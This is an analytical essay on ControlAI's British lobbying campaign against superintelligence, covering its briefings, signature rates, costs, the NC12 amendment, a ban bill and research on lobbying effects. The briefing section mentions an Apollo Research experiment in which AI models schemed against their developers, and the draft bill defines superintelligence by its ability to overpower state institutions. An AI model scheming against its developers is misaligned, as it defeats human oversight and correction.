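In Britain, ControlAI has relied more on talking to lawmakers one at a time than on advertising. It began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement on extinction risk, and in September one of them introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Nearly all the figures for this campaign come from ControlAI or people close to it.

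### What happens in a briefing

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff alone. She describes how she ran the briefings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

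She first looked for lawmakers interested in AI, but this was slow and produced few names, so she started emailing people she had no connection with. More replied than she expected. If someone didn't reply, she kept writing, because lawmakers' inboxes fill so quickly that an answer often depends on whose message is at the top when they look. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for persisting.

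Those who accepted got a 45-minute briefing. Around 80 to 85 per cent of them knew little about AI beyond using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. An MP has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff, so hardly anyone in these offices had time to read about the subject. Lawmakers liked being able to ask "silly questions". Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

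García Martínez starts with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are, points out the heads of the AI companies, and lets the lawmaker read down the list. If she opened by claiming that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker would ask how, and she would have to prove it with no authority of her own. After showing the list, she explains what worries the signatories. She tells the lawmaker that programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model learns from data, and its developers can't tell how it works by looking inside. She describes an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, in which models schemed against their developers' intentions. She adds that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to show that their products are safe before the public uses them.

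She keeps all this simple because a lawmaker who signs will have to defend the decision to colleagues and constituents in their own words. About 80 per cent of the pitch stays the same between meetings, and she uses the rest to test new arguments. She prefers to test them on staff, who ask more questions and admit what they haven't understood. She also brings recent newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI in which 87 per cent of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

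At the end of the meeting, García Martínez asks the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's statement publicly. The statement repeats the 2023 warning, praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Finally, García Martínez asks which colleagues might be interested and, if she has trouble reaching them, requests an introduction.

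ControlAI chose signatures as its measure of progress partly because they are easy to count. Miotti and colleagues argue that a new graduate can take responsibility for trying to raise this number without fooling themselves about their progress, and that each name makes the next lawmaker more willing to sign. García Martínez adds that parliamentarians are too polite to tell an advocate that a meeting wasted their time. A signature, an introduction or an offer to host an event is therefore better evidence than a compliment that the meeting was worthwhile.

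### Difficulties and answers

Some lawmakers suspect that company heads talk about extinction to attract investors. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Others find AI too unimpressive to fear. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". She responds with real examples of worrying behaviour, though she admits that they only partly solve the problem. When people assume that an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme against anyone, she explains that it only has to work out that its developer's plan doesn't serve its goals.

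One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, since that is what boards are for. A briefer can respond by asking whether boards always prevent harm, which few people would claim. Other lawmakers despair of regulation because governments have not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. The suggested reply is that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments should act now.

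The last reply is weaker than the others because it shows that acting late would be worse but doesn't address the lawmaker's doubt about whether governments can control such a technology at all. A sceptic might have pressed the point, but a briefing doesn't include one. At the Harvard event described earlier, Soares faced 35 minutes of counterarguments before anyone gave a second answer. A lawmaker who signs after hearing one side may waver when an AI company's lobbyist presents the other. ControlAI has not published how many signatories have later changed their minds.

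### From one in three to one in two

About one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met by mid-May 2025 signed. This was a surprise, because people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would put their name to such strong wording. A year later the rate was 48.5 per cent, according to a comparison, co-written by lgonza, of ControlAI with other British campaigns. That rate covers only lawmakers whom ControlAI met and who didn't already support the campaign at the time.

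About three full-time advisers worked on the British campaign, and by 5 May 2026 they had held just over 160 meetings. These figures allow a rough estimate of their productivity:

- Three advisers working for 16 months make 48 adviser-months, so 125 signatories is 2.6 per adviser-month.
- If 48.5 per cent of 160 meetings led to a signature, about 78 people signed after a meeting and 47 signed by other means.
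- Counting only the 78, the rate is 1.6 signatories per adviser-month.

The figure of 78 is approximate, because the 160 meetings include one with the Prime Minister's office and may include repeat visits. Of the other 47 signatures, lgonza attributes 5 to 10 to emails from constituents. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, or between 1,000 and 2,000 for each of those signatures. The remaining 40 or so lawmakers signed by email or before their meeting had properly begun. They needed only an invitation, and some of the 78 would probably have signed without a briefing too.

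If a third of the first 70 lawmakers signed, and 48.5 per cent of all 160 did, then about 60 per cent of the later ones signed. The pitch may have improved, and a longer list of colleagues' names may have reassured later lawmakers. But some of the first 70 may also have signed months after their briefing, in which case the rate rose by less than these figures suggest.

While the conversion rate rose, growth in the number of supporters slowed. Andrea (2026), a progress report by ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, puts the number at just over 110 by January 2026, an average of roughly eight new supporters a month. Over the next three months it grew by at most 15, or about five a month. The most receptive lawmakers may already have signed. The advisers may also have had less time for recruiting, since ControlAI wanted to turn its support into legislation in 2026. Another adviser would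 probably add fewer than 2.6 signatories a month.

### The cost of a signature

The progress report calls ControlAI's budget small but gives no figure, so any estimate of the cost per signatory depends on an assumption about pay. At the $160,000 a year that CAIP needed for each member of staff in Washington, three advisers would have cost $640,000 over 16 months. That is about $5,100 for each of the 125 signatories, or $8,200 for each of the 78 who signed after a meeting. Both figures would be halved if a London adviser costs half as much.

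These figures leave out the colleagues who helped. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees in this period. Counting 12 of them towards the British campaign at CAIP's rate gives a cost of $2.56 million, or about $20,500 per signatory. This is an overestimate because some of them worked on advertising or on other countries. The true cost per signatory is probably between $2,600 and $20,500.

At CAIP's rate of pay, each ControlAI meeting would have cost about $4,000, compared with roughly $4,500 for each of CAIP's. The two organisations therefore held about the same number of meetings per person, around three a month, though the ControlAI figure counts only advisers and the CAIP figure counts all staff. Most of the money presumably pays for emails, follow-up and preparation, since three meetings a month take up little of a person's time.

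### Who accepts a meeting

A conversion rate describes only the lawmakers who agreed to meet, who probably differ from those who refused. A lawmaker who already worries about AI has more reason to spend 45 minutes in a briefing about it. Introductions increase the difference, since supporters tend to suggest colleagues who think as they do.

Suppose an adviser emails 1,000 lawmakers, of whom 100 are already inclined to worry about AI. Of these 100, 80 accept a meeting and 64 sign. The other 900 are much less interested, so only 81 accept and 12 sign. The adviser has held 161 meetings and obtained 76 signatures, a conversion rate of 47 per cent, close to ControlAI's.

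The adviser now asks a donor for money to brief the remaining 839 lawmakers, and forecasts that 47 per cent of them, or 394, will sign. But only 20 of the 839 are inclined to worry. If each kind of lawmaker signs at the same rate as before, about 137 will sign, or 16 per cent, so the conversion rate falls by almost two-thirds even though the briefings are just as good.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the real difference between the two kinds of lawmaker could be smaller. ControlAI could help show how large it is by publishing how many lawmakers it invited, how many accepted and how many signed in each wave of invitations. If the share of invited lawmakers who signed fell from one wave to the next, that would suggest that early results came from the lawmakers who were easiest to persuade. Even a steady share wouldn't show how many would have signed without a briefing, because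 measuring that takes an experiment.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI's Canadian results are in some ways more striking than its British ones. According to Miotti and colleagues, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. In February 2026 he held more meetings with representatives than any other lobbyist or advocate in the country. This suggests that getting meetings doesn't require policy experience. Several parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed, with witnesses from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. But ControlAI hasn't reported what share of the Canadian lawmakers signed anything, so nobody can compare the Canadian and British conversion rates.

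Germany also has one employee. The progress report gives only a combined figure for the two countries, which rose from about 50 lawmakers to more than 100 in the first two months of 2026. Most of these lawmakers were probably Canadian.

In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by spring 2026. Miotti and colleagues say this took about one employee five months, while lgonza says it took slightly more than one employee nine months. Most of the contact was with staff, as it was for CAIP. Staffers can't sign a statement for a member, so the British method needs some adjustment in Congress. Miotti explains in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI has instead been showing a draft bill to congressional offices in both parties.

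Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since announced a bill of their own. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence and halt AI development more generally until the country has safety regulations. ControlAI wants other AI development to continue, and states on its American website that it doesn't support a moratorium on data centres. The announcement therefore suggests that the idea of a ban has spread, but it is poor evidence that ControlAI's draft persuaded anyone.

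### The comparison with eight other campaigns

ControlAI recruited 125 signatories in 16 months. After comparing it with eight British campaigns, lgonza and a co-author concluded that it recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. They used ControlAI's own figures for its campaign and let it comment on their draft. They declared the conflict of interest and published the draft for criticism.

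They chose the eight campaigns for variety in method, size and political setting, and all were well known and fairly successful. This sets a high standard for ControlAI, but the sample can't show how a typical campaign does because it leaves out the ones that failed. The monthly rates in the table are each campaign's total divided by its length in months.

| Campaign | Who supported it, and how | Total | Time | Per month |
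|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Lawmakers who signed its statement | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
| Zero Hour | MPs and peers who backed its climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge | MPs who backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Conservative MPs who accepted broad principles | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Politicians who signed letters against net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 1.4 |
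| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Local councillors who signed an online pledge | 1,152 | 2 months | 576 |
| Greenpeace | Voters who made a climate pledge | 223,737 | 12 months | 18,645 |
| Results UK | Members of the parliamentary groups it supports | 375 | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Friends of the Earth | MPs who signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

Greenpeace recruited voters and the Palestine campaign recruited councillors, so neither is a close comparison. Among the campaigns aimed at national lawmakers, only Friends of the Earth recruited faster than ControlAI. But Friends of the Earth and the People's Pledge counted only MPs, while about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster are peers, and another 32 supporters sit in devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited about three a month, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. Peers never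 face an election, so their signatures are probably easier to get.

ControlAI's efficiency advantage also depends on which campaign it is compared with. Zero Hour had one or two staff working on Parliament and gained between 1.9 and 3.7 parliamentary supporters per staff-month, a range that includes ControlAI's 2.6. Zero Hour also had about 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs. Friends of the Earth had 10 to 20 staff working on Parliament and recruited at most one MP per staff-month.

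The comparison also gives ControlAI's reach as 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, against 6.8 per cent of councillors for the Palestine campaign. ControlAI's figure is 125 people out of about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of the Commons and the Lords. The calculation therefore seems to include ControlAI's signatories from the devolved legislatures but not the other members of those legislatures. At Westminster alone, the share is about 6.6 per cent.

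The best argument in ControlAI's favour is that it started with a less familiar issue. Climate campaigners could appeal to laws already in force, and 61 per cent of the public wanted a referendum on the EU before the People's Pledge began. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But ControlAI could show lawmakers a warning signed by the heads of the industry it wanted to restrain, while climate campaigners had nothing like that from the oil companies.

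Lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's ask as "high", the same as Zero Hour's. Their example of a high ask is publicly backing specific legislation, which may put a career at risk. Zero Hour asks for that, but ControlAI's statement doesn't name a bill. ControlAI is asking a Labour government to keep its promise, so a Labour MP could sign the statement without opposing party policy. Lgonza and the co-author also call funding for ControlAI among the most cost-effective options, although they compare staff numbers and give no costs for any campaign.

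### Why a signature is not a law

Friends of the Earth began its campaign in May 2005. Signing its motion committed an MP to very little, but within 18 months the government had announced a climate bill, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. Zero Hour asked for more and has nearly twice as many supporters as ControlAI, yet its bill has not become law. The outcomes differed because a government with a majority adopted Friends of the Earth's proposal but not Zero Hour's. Support in Parliament can also fall sharply at an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs before the 2024 election and 49 after it.

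Besides signatures, ControlAI counts the speeches, articles, interviews and other public declarations that lawmakers it has briefed make about extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues put the British total at 21, when the statement had 120 supporters. Even if every declaration came from a different signatory, only about one in six had made one. The same article says lawmakers aren't impressed when an expert has signed one warning, because someone who fears everyone will die should keep talking about it, and by that standard most of the lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement are not yet very worried.

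Two of ControlAI's supporters in the Lords went further in January 2026. On 8 January Lord Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, which are almost exactly ControlAI's positions. But according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates, he also said that he had been interested in the subject all his life and had first raised it in the Lords in his twenties. ControlAI is therefore very unlikely to be the source of his concern, though it may have given him an occasion to speak.

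Three weeks later Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium. He began by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His thanks are better evidence of influence than most, because he didn't have to offer them. Such a short debate ends with a minister's answer and no vote, so it can put an idea on the record without obliging the government to act.

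### Amendment NC12

The next attempt was an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of ControlAI, proposed the amendment, called NC12, on 18 March 2026. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs signed it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The minister would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that NC12 could have been the first measure anywhere to define superintelligence in law.

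In early May the Commons had not yet considered NC12. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the Lords, so the Commons had probably not added NC12 to the bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has since rejected a kill switch, so both versions are unlikely to pass unless the government changes its mind.

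An amendment still has one advantage over a separate bill. The government will find time for its cyber security bill because it wants the bill to pass, so ministers have to respond to the amendments that MPs and peers press. They don't have the same reason to find time for a backbencher's bill.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill anyway, on 8 September 2026, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI had drafted the bill with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

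ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system would face up to life in prison. A company would face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the model to be destroyed. Good intentions and voluntary safety codes would be no defence.

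The draft also covers steps towards superintelligence. It would be an offence to work on AI systems that carry out AI research without human approval at each important stage. Deliberately and materially improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology would count as helping to build superintelligence. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it and report suspicious use.

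These provisions could cover much more than the systems named in the title. A model that becomes better at programming usually becomes better at hacking too, and the draft would require ministers to regulate skills that carry over in this way. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, might have to change much of its ordinary work. ControlAI can reply that a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late. Still, a lawmaker who signed a call for "binding regulation" has not agreed to life sentences or to limits on today's models, and some of the 125 may well withdraw their support.

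Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. If all of them had also signed ControlAI's statement, about three-quarters of its Westminster supporters were prepared to ask for a ban. The share is lower if some of them had not.

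By then the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation had alarmed many people who had never met ControlAI. The Labour MP Darren Jones, for example, wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene. ControlAI therefore can't take credit for all of that month's support. Sobel is better evidence of its influence, because he was calling for a ban well before the attack. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025), he proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal.

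Much of what ControlAI has achieved in the Commons depends on one MP, Sobel, who is behind both NC12 and the bill. An average cost per signatory doesn't reflect this. If ControlAI needed to approach hundreds of lawmakers to find one like him, the other signatures were partly a by-product of the search. If he would have taken up the cause anyway, ControlAI mainly gave him a draft and a list of allies.

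The bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, was scheduled for 13 November 2026. Bills like this very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government called this bill the wrong approach. Sobel had presented it mainly as a way to apply pressure, and wrote in July that it would force the government to reckon with the threat.

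Figueiredo (2026) reports that the UK government won't back a ban on superintelligent AI but is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Organisations that want audits or incident reporting might regard a law limited to such measures as a success. ControlAI believes that only a ban can prevent extinction, so it would probably see the same law as the sort of half-measure it warns against.

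## Predicting whether contact will change what lawmakers do

ControlAI hasn't published an experiment that shows how many of its signatories would not have signed without a briefing. On other subjects, political scientists have had voters, lobbyists and legislative staff contact some randomly chosen lawmakers but not others. The results range from no effect to a swing of 20 percentage points, so a forecast for AI depends on which of these experiments a briefing on extinction risk most resembles.

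### Emails about AI policy

One of the experiments, reported in Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), was about AI. The researchers worked with a non-partisan AI think tank that emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, inviting them to a webinar. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control group got only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

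Schiff and Schiff counted who clicked on the links and who registered for the webinar or attended it. Stories increased this engagement by 34 per cent over the control group and expert information by 28 per cent, but the difference between them was too small to be meaningful. These increases are relative, so if 3 per cent of the control group had responded, a 34 per cent increase would raise that to about 4 per cent. Ethics attracted as much interest as economics, and Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that this was true in both parties. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

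This is useful evidence for advocates about how to get a reply. It is little help in predicting what happens next, because clicking on a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and neither the arrest nor competition with China has much to do with extinction.

The webinar also took place almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, when many legislators had given AI little thought. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Hatz and colleagues can't be sure that ChatGPT caused this, but the 18-point rise is larger than nearly all the effects of contact described below. Officials still wanted help, as 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and only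 30 per cent felt well enough informed.

### Contact from constituents

Contact from voters has the largest effects. In an experiment Daniel Bergan published in 2009, randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators each received about three emails from volunteers in support of a bill. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of such campaigns on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the emails increased votes for the bill by 20 percentage points, although one of its footnotes gives 12. Three emails have more influence in New Hampshire than in most places because each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people.

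In 2011, Bergan and Rick Cole tested whether phone calls from voters would affect how Michigan legislators voted on a bill requiring public schools to adopt a policy on bullying. A consulting firm called voters, told them about a pupil who had killed himself after an assault by older students, and offered to connect them to their legislator. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports that legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The firm aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator, and aiming for 65 worked no better than aiming for 22. Bergan (2015) writes in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that state legislators hear from voters so rarely about most bills that a few calls may be enough to influence them. He expects smaller effects on subjects that get more publicity and divide the parties.

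Legislators also respond to learning what their voters think. In 2008, for *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. ControlAI already shows British lawmakers a national poll, and this experiment suggests that polls of individual constituencies would be worth paying for. Local results could also do harm, because a lawmaker who learns that voters oppose a ban has a new reason to vote against it.

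These state legislatures receive far fewer messages than Congress. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, each member of Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 a week more recently. The review scales up the two experiments, with some allowance for the attention Congress gets, and estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. ControlAI hopes eventually to produce 40,000 messages from a single appeal. By this estimate, they would have about a 2 per cent chance of changing the outcome if Congress were voting on a suitable bill. The estimate could be wrong by a large factor because it rests on one bill in each of two states.

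Sending more messages may not make lawmakers more responsive. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* describes a survey of state legislators in which the volume of messages did not affect how they responded on prominent issues, and a larger volume made them less responsive on obscure ones. The article attributes this to email, which has made messages so easy to generate that legislators go by whether they trust the source. A voter who stays on the line to speak to a legislator's office has at least made some effort.

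An organisation also has to persuade its supporters to write, and frightening them may make them less likely to do so. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes a test by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline on a list of 101,451 people. Emails about the threat of climate change to people's food or health made readers more concerned but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13 to 15 per cent. If warnings about extinction have the same effect, they could win agreement but reduce the number of letters. Personal appeals did better than standard ones when Hahrie Han asked members of a health campaign to sign a pledge. A standard email got a response from 3.7 per cent of members, and one that quoted their own earlier words back to them got a response from 11 per cent.

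### Contact from lobbyists, staff and donors

Advocates who brief lawmakers for a living are closer to lobbyists than to constituents, and the evidence on lobbyists is much less encouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments conducted in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. Lobbyists did not detectably change legislators' public positions in any of them.

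The experiment most like ControlAI's work took place in a Southern state. A disabled veteran who had been an intern in the legislature, and still attended its meetings, briefed members in their offices about bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him. They were no more likely to cosponsor the bills (add their names as supporters) than members nobody had briefed. But when an employee of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave other members the same information, they became about 4 percentage points more likely to cosponsor.

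This contrast suggests that legislators can use the information but discount it when it comes from an advocate. But the numbers are small. The staffer had 29 members to brief on four bills each, which gave 116 chances to gain a cosponsor, so 4 points is about five extra cosponsors. The raw difference was more than 10 points, but it shrank after accounting for two unusually popular bills that the staffer had been assigned by chance. The veteran's group had only 24 members, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect for him either.

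Some support for the staffer's result comes from the year before, when Adam Zelizer worked with the same staffer in the same legislature and found a rise of about 5 points. Nearly 10 per cent of legislators there supported a typical veterans' bill. Zelizer discusses his method in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a full-time legislature. Professional lobbyists for colleges emailed around 200 legislators and asked them to tweet in support of student aid or building grants. In two of the experiments, every legislator got the request and some also got a page of research, but the research made no difference. In the third, the control group heard nothing from the lobbyist, and nobody in either group tweeted. Legislators who got the research two years running were no more likely to support the request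 than those who never got it (1.2 per cent against 2.4 per cent).

Camp and colleagues also summarise two experiments by others. Alan Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee had no effect on legislators' support for its bill, though calls from constituents may have had some. Christian Grose and colleagues found that lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support for a budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner, but had no effect when it took place in the capitol building.

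Money helps people get a meeting. Kalla and Broockman had a political organisation ask 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, and described them at random as either constituents or donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for donors, even though the members weren't famous or known for large gifts. The experiment measured only who got a meeting, so it doesn't show that donors influenced what lawmakers did.

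Information can change what officials do when they have little reason to resist it. Jonas Hjort and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in an experiment in Brazil, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The letters are cheap and bring in revenue, and a mayor can order them without winning a vote against organised opponents. A minister deciding whether to require incident reports from AI companies is in a slightly similar position, but a backbencher asked to support a worldwide ban is not.

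| Experiment | Contact | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Emails from an AI think tank | Clicks and webinar attendance | 28 to 34% more |
| Bergan, New Hampshire | About three emails from volunteers | Vote on a bill | +20 points |
| Bergan and Cole | Constituents' phone calls | Vote on a bill | +12 points |
| Camp and colleagues | Briefings by a legislative staffer | Cosponsorship | +4 points |
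| Camp and colleagues | Briefings by a citizen advocate | Cosponsorship | None detected |
| Camp and colleagues | Emails from professional lobbyists | Supportive tweets | None detected |
| Grose and colleagues | Dinner with a legislator's staff | Public support | +12 points |
| Hjort and colleagues | Research findings given to mayors | Adoption of a policy | +10 points |

### Why contact works in some cases and fails in others

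Who makes contact seems to matter most. A constituent can vote against a legislator, and a legislative staffer has no client to please. A lobbyist has neither advantage, and the veteran's case suggests that sincerity and good relationships don't make up for the lack. Like lobbyists, ControlAI's advisers want a particular answer, but they begin with a list of signatories that includes the heads of the companies they hope to restrain. People tend to believe speakers who argue against their own interests. In an experiment by Adam Berinsky that Magee also describes, a false rumour about "death panels" cut support for Barack Obama's health law from 51 to 42 per cent. A correction by a Republican, whose party opposed the law, brought support back to 48 per cent, but after a correction by a Democrat it fell to 37. The experiment tested members of the public, and lawmakers may be harder to persuade.

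Contact also works better when an issue is obscure and when lawmakers have no firm opinion on it. School bullying got little press coverage in Michigan, and neither party had a settled position on the bill. Similarly, few British lawmakers had firm views on superintelligence in early 2025, since most of those ControlAI met had never heard anyone explain the risk. After the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, advocates will now find more interest in the subject, but also more competition for lawmakers' attention and more lawmakers who have taken sides.

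Timing may explain some of the failures. Camp and colleagues' lobbyists made contact when the bills were largely finished, and lobbying may achieve more while a bill's contents are still undecided. CAIP got three offices to change their drafts, and ControlAI helped write NC12, so both have worked at this earlier stage. The experiments' results can't all generalise, because party leaders, newspapers, donors and voters compete to influence the same vote and can't each move it by 12 points every time. Some of the large effects are probably partly due to luck or an unusually favourable bill.

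### What lobbying records can't show

Most research on lobbying uses public records of meetings, spending and votes. These records cover far more issues than the experiments, but they make it hard to tell whether lobbyists influenced lawmakers or were dealing with ones who already agreed with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying is mainly a subsidy to allies. In their account, lobbyists give sympathetic legislators research, political intelligence and labour so that those legislators can do more of what they already wanted to do.

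Comparing votes with meetings can mislead because lobbyists choose whom they meet. Suppose a lobbyist with no influence meets 20 allies, 18 of whom would have supported her bill anyway, and doesn't meet the other 80 legislators, 24 of whom support it. Support is then 90 per cent among those she met and 30 per cent among the rest, so she appears influential. If she had instead met the legislators least likely to agree, the same comparison would have made her appear ineffective.

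The subsidy theory also gives advocates a reason not to judge their work by how many lawmakers' minds they change. A backbench MP's office rarely has the skills or time to draft a criminal statute, so ControlAI's draft may have mattered even if Sobel already agreed with it.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009), the best-known study of lobbying in Washington, followed 98 issues over four years and found that policy didn't change at all on most of them. Defenders of existing policy have a great advantage because a proposal must pass several stages and they can stop it at any one. Attention is also scarce, so many proposals fail even though nobody works to defeat them. When policy did change, the change was often large. An organisation that waits for such a change will have no result to show in most years.

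Baumgartner and colleagues found that spending on lobbying and campaigns did little to predict who won. They were wary of this result because heavy spending on both sides may cancel out, and rich groups often ally with poor ones. Smith (2015), a former Missouri state senator, similarly found in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy in Missouri, while contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial one. But voters may contact legislators most when a bill already has momentum, so his finding about contact deserves less weight than the result of the Michigan experiment, which randomly assigned calls.

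### The industry's access and money

None of these experiments tested an advocate against opponents with the resources of the AI industry. In Britain, lgonza and a co-author searched official disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025 and counted 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters, while ControlAI had about one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 meetings, about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry.

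Industry voices reportedly outnumbered others at the department by 8.7 to one. With 28 non-industry meetings, that implies about 244 for the industry, so the 314 probably include some that fit neither category. In other respects the count is too low, because it leaves out special advisers, informal contact and everything MPs do. At least 12 AI companies and organisations also hired outside lobbying firms, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used three each.

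These meetings don't prove influence, and many may have been about investment, data centres or government contracts. The comparison is also between the industry's meetings with ministers and a campaign that mostly approached backbenchers. It still shows a weakness in that campaign, because the ministers who control Parliament's time hear from Google far more often than from anyone who wants a ban.

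In the United States the most visible spending is on elections. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that the two largest AI political committees had raised more than $200 million for the 2026 elections. They had spent at least $44 million by the end of June on 40 candidates for Congress. The two committees often oppose each other, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as money against regulation:

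- Leading the Future raised $125 million by the end of 2025, partly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework for AI.
- Public First Action raised $80 million by the end of June 2026 and is friendlier to state laws. Anthropic gave it $20 million, which it may use only to educate the public about AI policy.

Both accept some regulation, and they mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state laws. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced AI, shows how much such details matter. Leading the Future supported the final version, after the governor had weakened its penalties and reporting rules. But it spent about $8 million, five times what CAIP needed for a year, opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed for a stronger version.

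A committee can influence lawmakers without winning many races. Other politicians can see what happened to Bores and decide that a strict AI bill isn't worth the risk, even if a briefing has convinced them of the danger. No experiment has measured this deterrence, and records of meetings wouldn't show it.

### Whether extinction risk escapes the contest of interests

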